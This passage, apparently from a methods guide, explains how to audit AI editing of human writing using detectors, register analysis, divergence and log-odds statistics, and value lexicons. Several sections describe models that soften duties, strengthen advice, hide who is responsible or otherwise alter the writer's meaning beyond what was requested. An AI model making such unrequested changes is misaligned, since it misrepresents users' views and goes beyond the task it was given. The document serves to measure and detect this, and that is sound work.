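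An audit that averages across prompts or models could report a small effect even when the edits moved the texts far in opposite directions. In this breakdown, prompts to add detail raised entropy (+0.47), while prompts to be concise lowered it (−0.61). The grammar prompt reduced lexical diversity (−0.30), while every other category increased it. GPT-OSS raised entropy by 0.44, although entropy fell on average across the three models.

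### How well detectors find edited text

Shan and colleagues also tested whether a classifier using the 14 features could tell edited texts from unedited ones. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen edited text higher than a randomly chosen unedited one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose two edited texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two human texts score 0.6 and 0.2. The edited text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of an edited text with a human one, so the AUC is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75.

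The stylometric classifier reached an AUC of 0.80. The larger version of EditLens, a neural detector, reached 0.97. The difference is wider in practice. With cutoffs set so that each method wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, stylometry caught 34% of the edited texts and EditLens caught 91%. Averaging the two methods' scores gave an AUC of 0.94, which is worse than EditLens alone.

*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that estimates how heavily an AI has edited a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector needs only the edited version. The researchers used the originals only in training, when they measured how much each one differed from its edited version and taught a language model to predict that difference. They tried two measures: the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of the two texts, and the share of phrases in the edited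 text that closely match a phrase in the original.

Both measures can miss normative edits. The phrase measure counts a text as unchanged if the editor only deletes words. Cutting "after they reported mould" from the sentence about the evictions would count as no edit, although it removes much of the reason to blame the landlord. With cosine distance, the researchers labelled any text less than 0.03 from the original as fully human, because they considered such edits too small to affect authorship. Reversing one comparison in a long essay could easily produce a distance below that threshold.

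Thai and colleagues checked their measures against people's judgements. Three annotators looked at 100 human texts, each with two AI-edited versions, and chose the version they thought had more AI edits. Their choices agreed with the cosine measure at 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This supports using the measure to estimate how much a text was edited, but nobody asked the annotators whether the edited versions still made the same argument as the original.

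EditLens is also weakest on light edits, which is a problem for audits of grammar requests. In tests by Shan and colleagues, it flagged 98.9% of texts in which the model had changed 60–80% of the words, but only 46.8% of those in which it had changed 20% or less. The stylometric classifier flagged 68% of these lightly edited texts, but its cutoff produced many more false alarms. On a balanced test set, the classifier was correct 72.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for EditLens.

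A newer detector, *MixDetect* (2026), estimates AI editing word by word and combines the estimates into a score for the whole text. This score agrees closely with EditLens. The word-level scores could help a reader find the edited sentence when the original is missing. An auditor who has both versions can instead find every changed word by aligning them.

Both stylometry and EditLens detect editing, but an auditor already knows that B is an edited text. An AUC of 0.97 is no evidence that a detector can separate the normative edits from the control edits. Testing that would require running the detector on both kinds and calculating a new AUC. The existing scores are useful mainly for matching edits by how heavy they are. If a human and a model edit the same essay equally heavily, but only the model changes the conclusion, the amount of editing doesn't explain the difference.

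### When writers become more alike

Effect sizes measure how far the average moves, but a model can also make a set of texts more alike. Researchers call this homogenization and measure it as a loss of variance.

Suppose five essays take positions on a policy, scored from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly in favour), and two models edit them.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | Essay 4 | Essay 5 | Average | Variance |
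|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Model X | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Model Y | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 8 |

Model X has halved the strength of every opinion, but the average hasn't moved, so the paired and pooled effects are both zero. Model Y has pushed every writer one point towards the policy, and the variance hasn't moved. An auditor who looked only at averages would pass Model X, and one who looked only at variance would pass Model Y. (The variances here divide by five, because the example treats the five essays as the whole set.)

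*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) is the largest study of homogenization, covering more than 880,000 texts. Most belong to an observational part that tracked Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts month by month. After ChatGPT's release, writing complexity varied less from text to text in all three collections. Average complexity rose over the same period, so the average can shift while the spread narrows. But these texts are not pairs of original and edited text, and the mix of people writing may also have changed after 2022.

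In the experimental part, which is closer to an audit, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. They scored each text's complexity by averaging five measures, including lexical diversity, entropy and the distance between grammatically linked words. According to their summary, rewriting reduced the variance of this score by 21–50%.

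The detailed results are less uniform. With the two main prompts, variance fell in 11 of the paper's 12 combinations of model, prompt and type of text, by between 16% and about half, though one of these falls was not statistically significant. Variance rose by 23% in the twelfth, when Llama 3 was asked to rewrite abstracts with "the best syntax and grammar". All three models are now old, so the size of the effect may differ for current ones.

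The five complexity measures don't measure values. A fall in their variance means the texts became more alike in vocabulary and sentence structure, which could happen even if every writer's opinion stayed the same. Sourati and colleagues believe the core meaning did survive, because 87% of the embedding similarities between originals and rewrites were above 0.95, but embeddings can miss a reversed comparison. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs for similarity, with an average of 2.97 out of 3, but 20 pairs are too few to find occasional reversals.

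### Signals about a writer's traits and moral values

Sourati and colleagues then asked whether rewriting hides who the author is. They used texts by people whose traits they knew from other sources. One set of texts, for example, was Facebook posts by 2,691 users who had completed a questionnaire about their moral values. They trained classifiers to predict these traits from the original texts, then applied the same classifiers to the rewritten versions.

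Accuracy fell for every trait. The researchers measured it with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Rewriting lowered the classifiers' F1 for moral values from 0.640 to 0.578. Random guessing scored 0.521, so their margin over chance, already fairly small, fell by about half, from 0.119 to 0.057. For predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their speeches, F1 fell from 0.664 to 0.591, with random guessing at 0.490.

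The errors were also skewed. After rewriting, the classifiers more often predicted that an author had strong moral concerns and more often labelled Republicans as Democrats. They also tended to predict that authors were older and less empathetic. Blurred signals alone should have produced more balanced errors.

These results don't directly show that models push texts towards stronger moral views and the political left, because the classifiers predict facts about the author rather than what the text argues. A Republican's speech could lose some informal phrasing that is more common among Republicans and still oppose the same tax. The classifiers were also trained only on human writing, so they may make different mistakes on polished prose. This difference in error between originals and edited versions, called differential measurement error, can look like a change in views.

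The study also looked at which words carried the signals. In the original Facebook posts, people who valued loyalty used slightly more words about family and friends. After rewriting, the link with family words was still statistically significant, but the link with friend words wasn't. The drop was small, though, with the correlation for friend words falling from 0.075 to 0.060. The correlation between valuing purity and using religious words barely changed, from 0.206 to 0.211.

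Sourati and colleagues compared their predictions with the post writers' questionnaires, so their results can't distinguish a change in a post's values from a change in the style that had helped to identify its writer. To test whether the posts themselves expressed different values after rewriting, an auditor could ask readers to judge both versions of each post without telling them which was the original.

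## Register analysis and the language of obligation, doubt and judgement

Authorship methods favour words that stay the same when a writer's opinion changes. Register analysis also counts grammatical features, but its lists include some words for giving orders, expressing doubt and making recommendations, such as "must", "maybe" and "urge". It therefore has a better chance of detecting an edit that turns a duty into a suggestion. But the same lists also include contractions, long words and other features that change whenever a text becomes more formal.

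### Biber's dimensions

Multidimensional analysis, the standard method of register analysis, was set out by Douglas Biber in a 1988 book comparing speech and writing. A program tags the words in a large collection of texts and counts 67 features, including past-tense verbs, contractions, several kinds of modal verb, and nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "eviction"). Factor analysis, a statistical technique, then finds groups of features whose counts rise and fall together. Stories, for example, tend to have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while legal contracts have few of either, so both features belong to a dimension that Biber interpreted as narrative.

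Biber described six dimensions. The first runs from involved, conversational language to dense, informational prose. The fourth, which he called the overt expression of persuasion, is the most relevant to normative edits. Each feature has a loading on each dimension, which shows how strongly the two go together and in which direction. To score a text, the researcher adds and subtracts z-scores:

dimension score = sum of z-scores of features with positive loadings − sum of z-scores of features with negative loadings

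A feature counts only towards the dimension on which it loads most strongly, and only if that loading is strong enough. All counted features have equal weight.

The persuasion dimension has six features, all with positive loadings. In the invented example below, a model edits a 1,000-word letter to a school board and changes four uses of "must" to "may wish to". The rates are based on 1,000 words and exclude the eight words these edits add.

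| Feature | Reference average (standard deviation) | Original rate | z | Edited rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitives ("to publish") | 15 (5) | 20 | 1.0 | 24 | 1.8 |
| Prediction modals ("will", "would") | 6 (4) | 8 | 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Suasive verbs ("demand", "urge") | 3 (3) | 6 | 1.0 | 6 | 1.0 |
| Conditional clauses ("if", "unless") | 2 (2) | 2 | 0.0 | 2 | 0.0 |
| Necessity modals ("must", "should") | 2 (2) | 8 | 3.0 | 4 | 1.0 |
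| Split auxiliaries ("will never agree") | 5 (3) | 5 | 0.0 | 5 | 0.0 |
| **Dimension score** | | | **5.5** | | **4.3** |

The score falls by 1.2, as it should. Losing the necessity modals lowers it by 2.0, but the infinitives in "may wish to publish" raise it by 0.8. The dimension measures how much a text sounds like persuasive writing in general, so it can miss changes in what the text recommends. The call for balance in pair (d) would raise the score, because "it is important to consider both sides" contains an infinitive. An auditor should therefore check the separate features as well as the total.

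The control edit in pair (f), which expands contractions, does not change the persuasion score but lowers the score on the first dimension, where contractions count as a sign of involved language. Scoring these dimensions separately is one advantage over Delta, which would combine the expanded contractions and a lost "must" in a single distance.

Results also depend on the tagging program. Biber's own tagger isn't publicly available, but *The Multi-Feature Tagger of English (MFTE)* explains that other researchers can rebuild it from the rules in his book. The newer tools don't all count the same words. According to *MDNE Necessity modals*, a reference page comparing them, one tool counts only "must", "ought" and "should", while another also counts "have to" and "need to". If a model changed "must" to "need to", the first tool would report a lost obligation and the second would report no change.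 Biber's list of hedges includes "maybe" but not "perhaps", so it would miss the "perhaps" that disappeared from the student's essay on self-driving cars.

### What the dimensions show about model writing

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used Biber's dimensions to compare 16 models with human writers. They gave each model the first 500 words of a text, asked it to continue in the same style, and compared the result with what the human had written next. Most models moved towards informational prose and away from phrases that depend on the situation, such as "over there". They reproduced the narrative dimension fairly well.

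The researchers first compared the two parts of each human text. On the first dimension, the second parts scored 1.5 points lower on average, and scores on the persuasion dimension also shifted considerably. An edit pair avoids this drift because both versions cover the same content. But the difference between two parts of an original is still useful for judging the size of a change between versions, since a smaller change is within the range of one person's writing.

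An auditor who uses this measure should divide each model's average shift by the standard deviation of the differences, instead of the standard error that Milička and colleagues used. The standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, so the same shift would score about twice as high with four times as many texts.

Looking at features one by one is often more informative. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) examined 66 of Biber's features this way, using a similar continuation task. The study started with 12,000 texts, from podcasts to academic articles, and kept the 8,290 for which all six models produced usable output. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances") at 5.3 times the human rate (paired effect size 1.38) and nominalizations at 2.1 times (1.23). Llama 3 base models stayed much closer to human rates than the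 instruction-tuned versions, which had extra training to carry out requests.

GPT-4o used the agentless passive, which removed the manager from pair (e), at roughly half the human rate. But a nominalization can hide the person responsible just as well. For example, "The manager ignored three warnings" could become "There was a failure to act on three warnings", which contains no passive. An auditor who counted only passives might conclude that a model had made blame clearer when it had used nominalizations to hide the person responsible instead.

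Both studies tested continuation, where the model chooses the content as well as the wording. Their results suggest which features to check in an edit, but they can't show how often a model changes those features when it edits someone else's finished text.

### Which words carry a judgement

Biber's features come from grammar, and only some of them concern opinion. The linguist Ken Hyland instead classifies words by what writers use them to do. Hedges ("perhaps", "might") withhold full commitment to a claim, boosters ("clearly", "certainly") express confidence in it, and attitude markers ("unfortunately", "surprisingly") show how the writer feels about it.

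Whether a change to one of these words is normative depends on the claim it applies to, as these invented edits show.

| Original | Edited version | What changed | Effect on values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You must report the leak." | "You could report the leak." | Necessity modal | Removes a duty |
| "She must be tired." | "She is probably tired." | Necessity modal | None, since "must" expressed a guess |
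| "Perhaps the mayor should resign." | "The mayor should resign." | Hedge | Strengthens a recommendation |
| "The pipe is perhaps 40 years old." | "The pipe is 40 years old." | Hedge | None, though a factual claim is now more certain |
| "The fee is clearly unfair." | "The fee is unfair." | Booster | Slightly weakens a criticism |
| "Unfortunately, the strike continued." | "The strike continued." | Attitude marker | Removes the writer's regret |
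| "I don't support the ban." | "I do not support the ban." | Contraction | None |

A program that counts "must" would record the same loss in the first two rows. A better tagger could separate duties from guesses, but someone would still have to check whose view each sentence expresses, since "The union says we must strike" reports the union's view.

Counts of negations also need careful interpretation. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that scientific texts modified by models contained more negations than the human versions. An added "not" can reverse a claim, but it can also come from changing "unfair" to "not fair", which barely changes the judgement.

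Obligations can also appear without a modal verb, as in "Schools have an obligation to publish their figures". *DocuScope Tags (Full Dictionary)* describes a rhetorical dictionary with a category for responsibility, whose examples include "supposed to", "requirements" and "obligations". Adding such a category would stop an auditor from reporting a lost duty when the model had only replaced a modal verb with a noun.

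Appraisal theory, which James Martin and Peter White set out in 2005, describes evaluation in finer detail. It has three parts. Attitude covers feelings, judgements of people's conduct, and assessments of things and events. Engagement covers how far writers make room for other views, and graduation covers how strongly they put their own. When "cruel" became "unfortunate" in the sentence about the landlord, a judgement of conduct became an assessment of an event. Both words are negative, so a count of negative words wouldn't change.

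Martin and White also distinguish evaluation that a text states from evaluation that it only prompts readers to make. In the sentence about the evictions, "after they reported mould" is an example of the second kind. No word list will find this kind reliably, because almost any fact can prompt readers to blame someone in the right context. People can code it by hand, but this is slow, and careful readers may disagree.

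There is some evidence that models change how writers express certainty. Reinhart and colleagues cite work by Jiang and Hyland, who found that ChatGPT's argumentative essays had fewer epistemic stance markers (expressions of how sure the writer is) and fewer human subjects than students' essays. These markers include both hedges and boosters, so we can't tell from a lower total whether the essays sounded more or less certain. Models also differed in Reinhart and colleagues' own tests, where the GPT-4o models used words such as "barely" and "nearly" more often than people did, and all the Llama models used them less often. An audit should therefore count hedges and boosters separately and report both for each model.

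### Three models revise 300 personal stories

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) is the most detailed study of register change in edited texts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each revised 300 first-person stories under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. The stories averaged 244 words and came from sources including Reddit, oral histories and written recollections. One prompt asked the model only to rewrite the story, another to improve it while preserving its meaning, and the third to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

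The table shows how the 13 markers changed under the first prompt, averaged over the three models.

| Marker | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text taken up by the 50 commonest words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Share of function words | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Honoré's R (higher when more of the vocabulary appears only once) | +32.7% | +1.74 |
| MTLD (higher when a text goes longer without repeating words) | +52.7% | +1.59 |
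| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Yule's K (higher when a text repeats words more) | −19.9% | −0.91 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

All 39 combinations of marker and model showed statistically significant changes. With 300 pairs, a paired effect of only about 0.11 would pass the usual test, so the effect sizes are more informative. Their absolute values averaged 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini, so the choice of model made a large difference to how heavily the stories changed.

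Those averages mix two kinds of effect size, so the last three rows aren't directly comparable with the rest. Van Nuenen used pooled effects for the first ten markers and paired effects for the last three, which are emotion words, first-person pronouns and contractions. If contraction rates before and after editing correlated at 0.8, for example, the paired effect of −0.48 would correspond to a pooled effect of about −0.30.

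Contractions were also the least consistent marker. They fell overall, but for GPT-5.4 they fell in oral histories and rose in Reddit posts and recollections. An auditor who treats the loss of contractions as a universal sign of model editing could easily misjudge a particular kind of text.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. The effects on emotion words and word length shrank by about 55%, but those on first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10–15%. Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. With Claude, the instruction also made the stories more alike. Variance fell in 95% of 58 stylistic features, compared with 78% under the first prompt.

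Van Nuenen then tested whether a program could match each rewrite to its original by style. The program compared the rewrite with all 300 originals and picked the closest, so guessing would succeed 0.3% of the time. Under the first prompt, it found the right original for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Word-based features gave similar results. Claude's and Gemini's edits had therefore removed nearly all the stylistic links between a rewrite and its original. A reader could probably still match most of these rewrites by their events, and their embeddings also remained close to those of the originals.

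### Changes in how the narrators tell their stories

Five further markers come closer to values, because they measure where narrators stand in relation to events and how they explain them.

| Marker | Effect, meaning-preserving prompt | Effect, voice-preserving prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses with action or perception verbs | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| First-person actions ("I walked") | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Hindsight ("looking back", "I now realize") | +0.49 | +0.33 |
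| Causal connectives ("because", "therefore") | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Abstract nouns ("situation", "realization") | +0.58 | +0.14 |

The loss of causal connectives could matter because they often assign responsibility. If "I quit because my manager lied" becomes "My manager lied, and I quit", the reader has to infer the writer's reason for leaving. But a causal connective can also explain an event without assigning responsibility, such as why a bus was late, and the study didn't separate the two uses. The measurement is also fairly noisy. When the models revised 50 stories three times each, the results for connectives agreed less closely than those for most other markers. The increase in hindsight phrases could matter too, since "I now realize" often introduces a lesson that the writer may not have drawn.

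None of the 18 markers counts necessity modals, suasive verbs, hedges or boosters, so they can miss a change in the strength of advice. In one of the study's examples, a chief financial officer had told an interviewer, "I wouldn't just shut yourself off to those opportunities." Asked only to rewrite the story, Gemini changed this to "I urge you never to close yourself off to the unknown." Van Nuenen presents the passage as an example of more elaborate vocabulary, but the edit also turns mild advice into an emphatic recommendation. Biber's persuasion dimension would register the change because it counts suasive verbs, such as "urge", and infinitives, such as "to close".

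In another example, a writer described comforting a stranger online and feeling "the purest form of happiness" at having made someone's day better. Claude, instructed to preserve the author's voice, added that the feeling was "Not proud, not accomplished", though the writer hadn't mentioned pride. The addition makes the narrator seem more modest, and a reader might judge them more kindly. A program could count the added negations, but the count wouldn't show that they concerned a virtue.

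These examples are a reason to check such stories for normative edits, but van Nuenen chose them for their large stylistic effects, so they can't show how common such edits are. The prompts were also much looser than a request to correct grammar.

The study has no human-edit baseline, but the student essays provide one for a different genre. Abdulhai and colleagues found that when people revised their own essays, the frequency of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. Under the loosely worded "minimal edits" prompt, models cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%. The fall in pronouns is much larger than the 8.6% fall in first-person pronouns in van Nuenen's stories, possibly because a personal story needs its narrator, while an argumentative essay can lose every "I think" and remain grammatical. If so, the loss matters more for an audit in the essays, because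 cutting "I think" from "I think the cars are unsafe" presents the writer's opinion as fact.

### Do model edits add or remove function words?

Van Nuenen found that function words became rarer after editing. Shan and colleagues reported the opposite in a much larger corpus. They found a sharp fall in lexical density, which they describe as a loss of content words relative to function words. The two studies used different definitions, texts and models, any of which could explain the conflict.

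Van Nuenen used a grammatical tagger to count articles, prepositions, pronouns, auxiliaries and conjunctions. Shan and colleagues used a fixed list of very common words from NLTK, a language-processing toolkit. They counted a token (a word or punctuation mark) as a content word if it consisted of letters and wasn't on the list. They then calculated lexical density by dividing the number of content words by the number of tokens. Adding commas therefore lowers lexical density even if every word stays the same, but only slightly. In a text with 250 words, 25 punctuation marks and 125 content words, five extra commas would lower it from 45.5% to 44.6%. Punctuation also became slightly rarer in six of the eight categories of edit that Shan and colleagues studied, which would raise lexical density.

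The word list includes "should" and "can" but not "must" or "may", which matters more to an auditor. Changing "must" to "should" therefore removes a content word by this definition, while a grammatical tagger counts both as auxiliaries. Such changes are far too rare to explain the conflict, but they show that a vocabulary measure can change when a model softens a duty yet stay the same when it removes one, as in a change from "must" to "may".

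The type of text explains a little more. In the breakdown by source, lexical density fell only for Wikipedia articles and rose for the other four types, including Reddit stories (+0.45), the closest match to van Nuenen's narratives. Encyclopedia articles are already dense with nouns, so a model may have less room to remove function words from them.

The paper's breakdown by type of edit contradicts its overall figure of −3.10, most likely because the overall figure is wrong. Differences between models can't explain the discrepancy, because the overall figure and the breakdowns cover the same three models.

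Without that figure, the studies largely agree. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* also found that text modified by models was lexically denser and had fewer conjunctions, although the linguistic features it studied explained only about 6% of the variation between human and modified texts. The fall in pronouns in the student essays is consistent with this. An auditor can therefore expect function words to become rarer when a model rewrites a text freely. Lexical density barely changed under Shan and colleagues' grammar prompt, so a clear fall in function words after such a request would suggest that the model had done more than correct the grammar.

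## Counting which words appear and disappear

Register analysis can only count features that someone chose in advance. Biber's list has no entry for "illegal" or "undocumented", so it would miss the changed label in pair (b). Lexical-shift statistics compare every word in the originals and the edited versions, so they can reveal changes the auditor didn't think to look for. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much word frequencies changed overall, and a log-odds ratio identifies which words changed.

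### How far the vocabulary moved

To calculate Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), an auditor turns each text into a list of proportions. If "the" accounts for two of a text's five words, its proportion is 0.4. Call the original's list P, the edited version's list Q, and the average of the two M. Then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ P(w) × log₂(P(w) ÷ M(w)) + ½ × Σ Q(w) × log₂(Q(w) ÷ M(w))

Each sum runs over all the words, and a word missing from a text adds nothing to that text's sum. The result is 0 if the two lists are identical and 1 if the texts have no words in common.

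Suppose a model changes "The landlord cheated the tenant" to "The landlord misled the tenant". The proportion of "cheated" is 0.2 in the original and 0 in the edited version, so its average proportion is 0.1. It contributes 0.2 × log₂(0.2 ÷ 0.1) = 0.2 to the first sum, and "misled" contributes the same to the second. The other words have the same proportions in both texts, so they contribute nothing.

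JSD = ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.2

The edit replaced one word in five, and the JSD is 0.2. The JSD equals the fraction of words replaced whenever an edit removes every use of some words and puts in words the text didn't contain before. Other replacements produce a smaller JSD, so for texts of equal length, a JSD of 0.2 means that at least 20% of the words changed.

Changing "cheated" to "swindled" would also score 0.2, although it keeps the accusation that "misled" softens. "The tenant cheated the landlord" would score 0.

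Researchers often report the square root of the divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is about 0.45 for the landlord sentence. Readers need to know which of the two is being reported, because doubling the distance quadruples the divergence.

### Why short texts differ even when nothing has changed

Two texts can differ by chance in how often they use a word. Suppose an auditor compares only the hedges in two texts, each text has two hedges, and the writer is equally likely to choose "perhaps" or "maybe" for each one.

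| Outcome | Chance | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts have the same mix of hedges | 3/8 | 0 |
| One text uses both words, the other repeats one | 1/2 | 0.31 |
| One text uses only "perhaps", the other only "maybe" | 1/8 | 1 |

The average divergence is ½ × 0.31 + ⅛ × 1, or about 0.28, although the writer's habits never changed.

Longer texts reduce the problem. If two independent texts each have n words, drawn from the same V fairly common words, the average divergence is roughly:

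expected JSD ≈ (V − 1) ÷ (4 × n × ln 2)

For 50 words and two 500-word texts, that gives a divergence of about 0.035, or a distance of 0.19. Doubling the length of the texts halves the divergence. Real essays also contain hundreds of words that appear only once, which raise the divergence and make the formula unreliable, so it is better to estimate the divergence by simulation.

The divergence between a text and a model's edit of it is exactly 0 if the model changes nothing. But a free paraphrase is partly a new sample of words, so it would score above 0 even if it kept all the writer's habits and opinions. An auditor should therefore compare the model's divergence with that of human edits to the same texts, rather than with zero.

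### Which words moved

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, looked for the words that best separated Democratic from Republican speeches about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's word proportions from the other's put "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one, because very common words vary most in absolute terms. Ratios gave too much weight to rare words instead. Republicans had 5.4 times higher odds of using a form of "baby", which is informative, but 7.4 times higher odds of using "April", which is not.

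Deleting function words beforehand doesn't solve this. It would remove "her", which matters a great deal in a debate about abortion, and leave other common words such as "Senate" near the top.

Their solution compares the odds of each word in two sets of texts, stabilizes the estimate with a prior, and divides the result by its uncertainty. In an audit, let a be a word's count in all the originals and b its count in all the edited versions, and let N_A and N_B be the total numbers of words in each set. The prior adds P imaginary words to each set, including p uses of that word.

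log-odds change = ln((b + p) ÷ (N_B + P − b − p)) − ln((a + p) ÷ (N_A + P − a − p))

z = log-odds change ÷ √(1 ÷ (a + p) + 1 ÷ (b + p))

An informative prior gives each word a share of the imaginary text that matches its frequency in ordinary writing of the same kind. (The "Dirichlet" in the method's full name is the probability distribution that describes this prior.) The prior pulls both sides towards normal usage, so a word needs more evidence to stand out, and a larger P increases the evidence needed. Monroe and colleagues took their proportions from Senate speeches on all topics and set the size of the prior at 500 words per party per day.

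In the invented example below, 100 originals contain 50,000 words in total, and so do their edited versions. The prior has 10,000 words.

| Word | Originals (a) | Edited versions (b) | Prior (p) | Log-odds change | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 3,000 | 3,100 | 600 | +0.03 | +1.2 |
| must | 60 | 30 | 10 | −0.56 | −2.8 |
| undocumented | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | +1.32 | +1.2 |

For "must", the log-odds change is ln(40 ÷ 59,960) − ln(70 ÷ 59,930), or −0.56. The uncertainty is √(1/70 + 1/40), or about 0.20, which gives a z-score of −2.8. Ranking by raw counts would put "the" first, and ranking by ratios would put "undocumented" first. Ranking by z-score puts "must" first, which is the change most worth an auditor's time.

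In the Senate speeches, the z-scores showed how each party framed the issue. Republicans talked about the baby and the details of the procedure, while Democrats talked about women and their right to choose. Adding the informative prior replaced several common words in the Republican top 20 with words such as "infant" and "brutal".

It replaced "not", among other words, which suits a study of political framing. But an auditor should report "not" separately, along with "must", "should" and similar words, whatever their rank.

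The method can also count phrases. Monroe and colleagues describe "death tax" as a well-known example of party-coordinated language. A model that changed it to "estate tax" would alter the writer's framing, but single-word counts would show fewer uses of "death", which could have many other causes.

A long ranking will contain false alarms. With a 5% error rate, 5,000 unchanged words would produce about 250. Monroe and colleagues tested a stricter prior, which sets most differences to exactly zero, on senators' speeches congratulating sports teams, where they expected no partisan divide. Only a few very small differences remained. Control edits can provide the same kind of check in an audit.

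### Resampling whole documents

The z-score formula treats every word as a separate random draw. Edit pairs violate this assumption in two ways, which cause errors in opposite directions.

The formula does not account for the way words cluster within documents. If all 30 lost uses of "must" in the invented example came from one essay that listed a school's rules, the formula would still give −2.8, the same as if 30 essays had each lost one. It would then overstate the evidence that the model softens duties in general. The formula also does not account for the fact that the edited versions are partly copies of the originals, so the counts in both rise and fall together. This can make a small but consistent change look less certain than it is.

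Resampling by document, a form of bootstrapping, deals with both problems:

1. Draw 100 edit pairs at random from the 100 available, allowing repeats and keeping each original with its edited version.
2. Recount the words and recalculate the log-odds change.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

If one essay is responsible for the whole fall in "must", about 37% of the resamples (0.99¹⁰⁰) would leave it out and show no loss. If 30 essays each lost one "must", nearly all the resamples would show a loss of between 20 and 40.

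When several models or prompts have edited the same original, the auditor should sample originals and include all the edited versions of each one. Otherwise one unusual essay would count as several independent pieces of evidence.

### Value lexicons

A log-odds table may list hundreds of words, few of them frequent enough to judge alone. Value lexicons group words into categories so that an auditor can count them together:

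- The Moral Foundations Dictionary sorts words of praise and condemnation under headings such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.
- The NRC Emotion Lexicon links words to eight emotions, including anger, fear and trust, and to positive or negative sentiment.
- LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count) has more than 90 categories, covering grammar as well as psychological themes.

The usual score is the share of a text's words that belong to a lexicon category. It is quick and easy to check, but it counts each word in isolation. The examples below use an invented fairness list containing "fair", "unfair" and "cheat".

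| Original | Edited version | What the list registers | What happened to the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The fee is unfair." | "The fee is not fair." | Condemnation becomes praise | Almost nothing |
| "The advert called him a cheat." | "The advert criticised him." | A lost condemnation | The writer's view is the same, but the report is vaguer |
| "A fair number of tenants left." | "Many tenants left." | Lost praise | Nothing, since "fair" meant "large" |
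| "The manager ignored three warnings." | "Three warnings were ignored." | Nothing | The blame has lost its target |

Negation, quotation and word sense cause the first three errors. Models change how writers phrase things, so these errors can be more frequent in one version than the other, rather than equally frequent in both, which would mostly add noise. For example, if a model changed "perks" to "benefits" and the word list included only "benefits", the student's essay on self-driving cars would score as more positive after editing, even if the comparison had kept its direction. Classifiers that process whole sentences can avoid some of these mistakes, though they make others.

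Cutting function words also raises lexicon scores. Suppose a 500-word essay has 20 positive words and a model deletes 50 function words. The positive rate rises from 40 to 44.4 per thousand words, an 11% increase, although the model added no positive words. The rate per content word would not change.

Some LIWC scores measure the qualities they are named after only indirectly. The analytical thinking score, for example, is calculated from function words. Articles and prepositions raise it, while pronouns, auxiliary verbs and negations lower it. Deleting "I think" therefore raises a text's score even if its reasoning hasn't improved.

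### Excess vocabulary

Kobak and colleagues (2025) developed a method that needs no edit pairs. They used the share of biomedical abstracts containing a given word before ChatGPT to project how common the word should be later, and compared the projection with what authors actually published:

excess = observed share − expected share

If a word is expected to appear in 2% of abstracts but appears in 5%, the excess is 3 percentage points. If models caused the whole excess, they affected at least 3% of the abstracts. The true figure could be much higher, because many edited abstracts won't contain that word.

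Counting words across a population of texts can show that a field's vocabulary shifted. An auditor could count "must" or "unfair" as easily as a fashionable verb. But the counts can't show what any author wrote before a model edited the text, or whether the author asked for the change.

### Three models revise 86 student essays

Abdulhai and colleagues applied several of these measures to the student essays on self-driving cars, which date from 2021. The researchers gave each first draft to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku with five kinds of request:

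- a general request to revise the essay
- a "minimal" request, which actually asked for a rewrite of similar length
- a request to revise for grammar
- a request to finish the essay, treating the text as its first paragraph
- a request to expand the ideas with more detail and depth

The last two ask for new material, so only the first three can say much about unrequested changes.

The researchers calculated the JSD between each essay's first draft and its revision. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. When given the general request and the expert's feedback, claude-haiku averaged 0.476, and gpt-5-mini reached nearly three times the human level, with many essays above 0.7.

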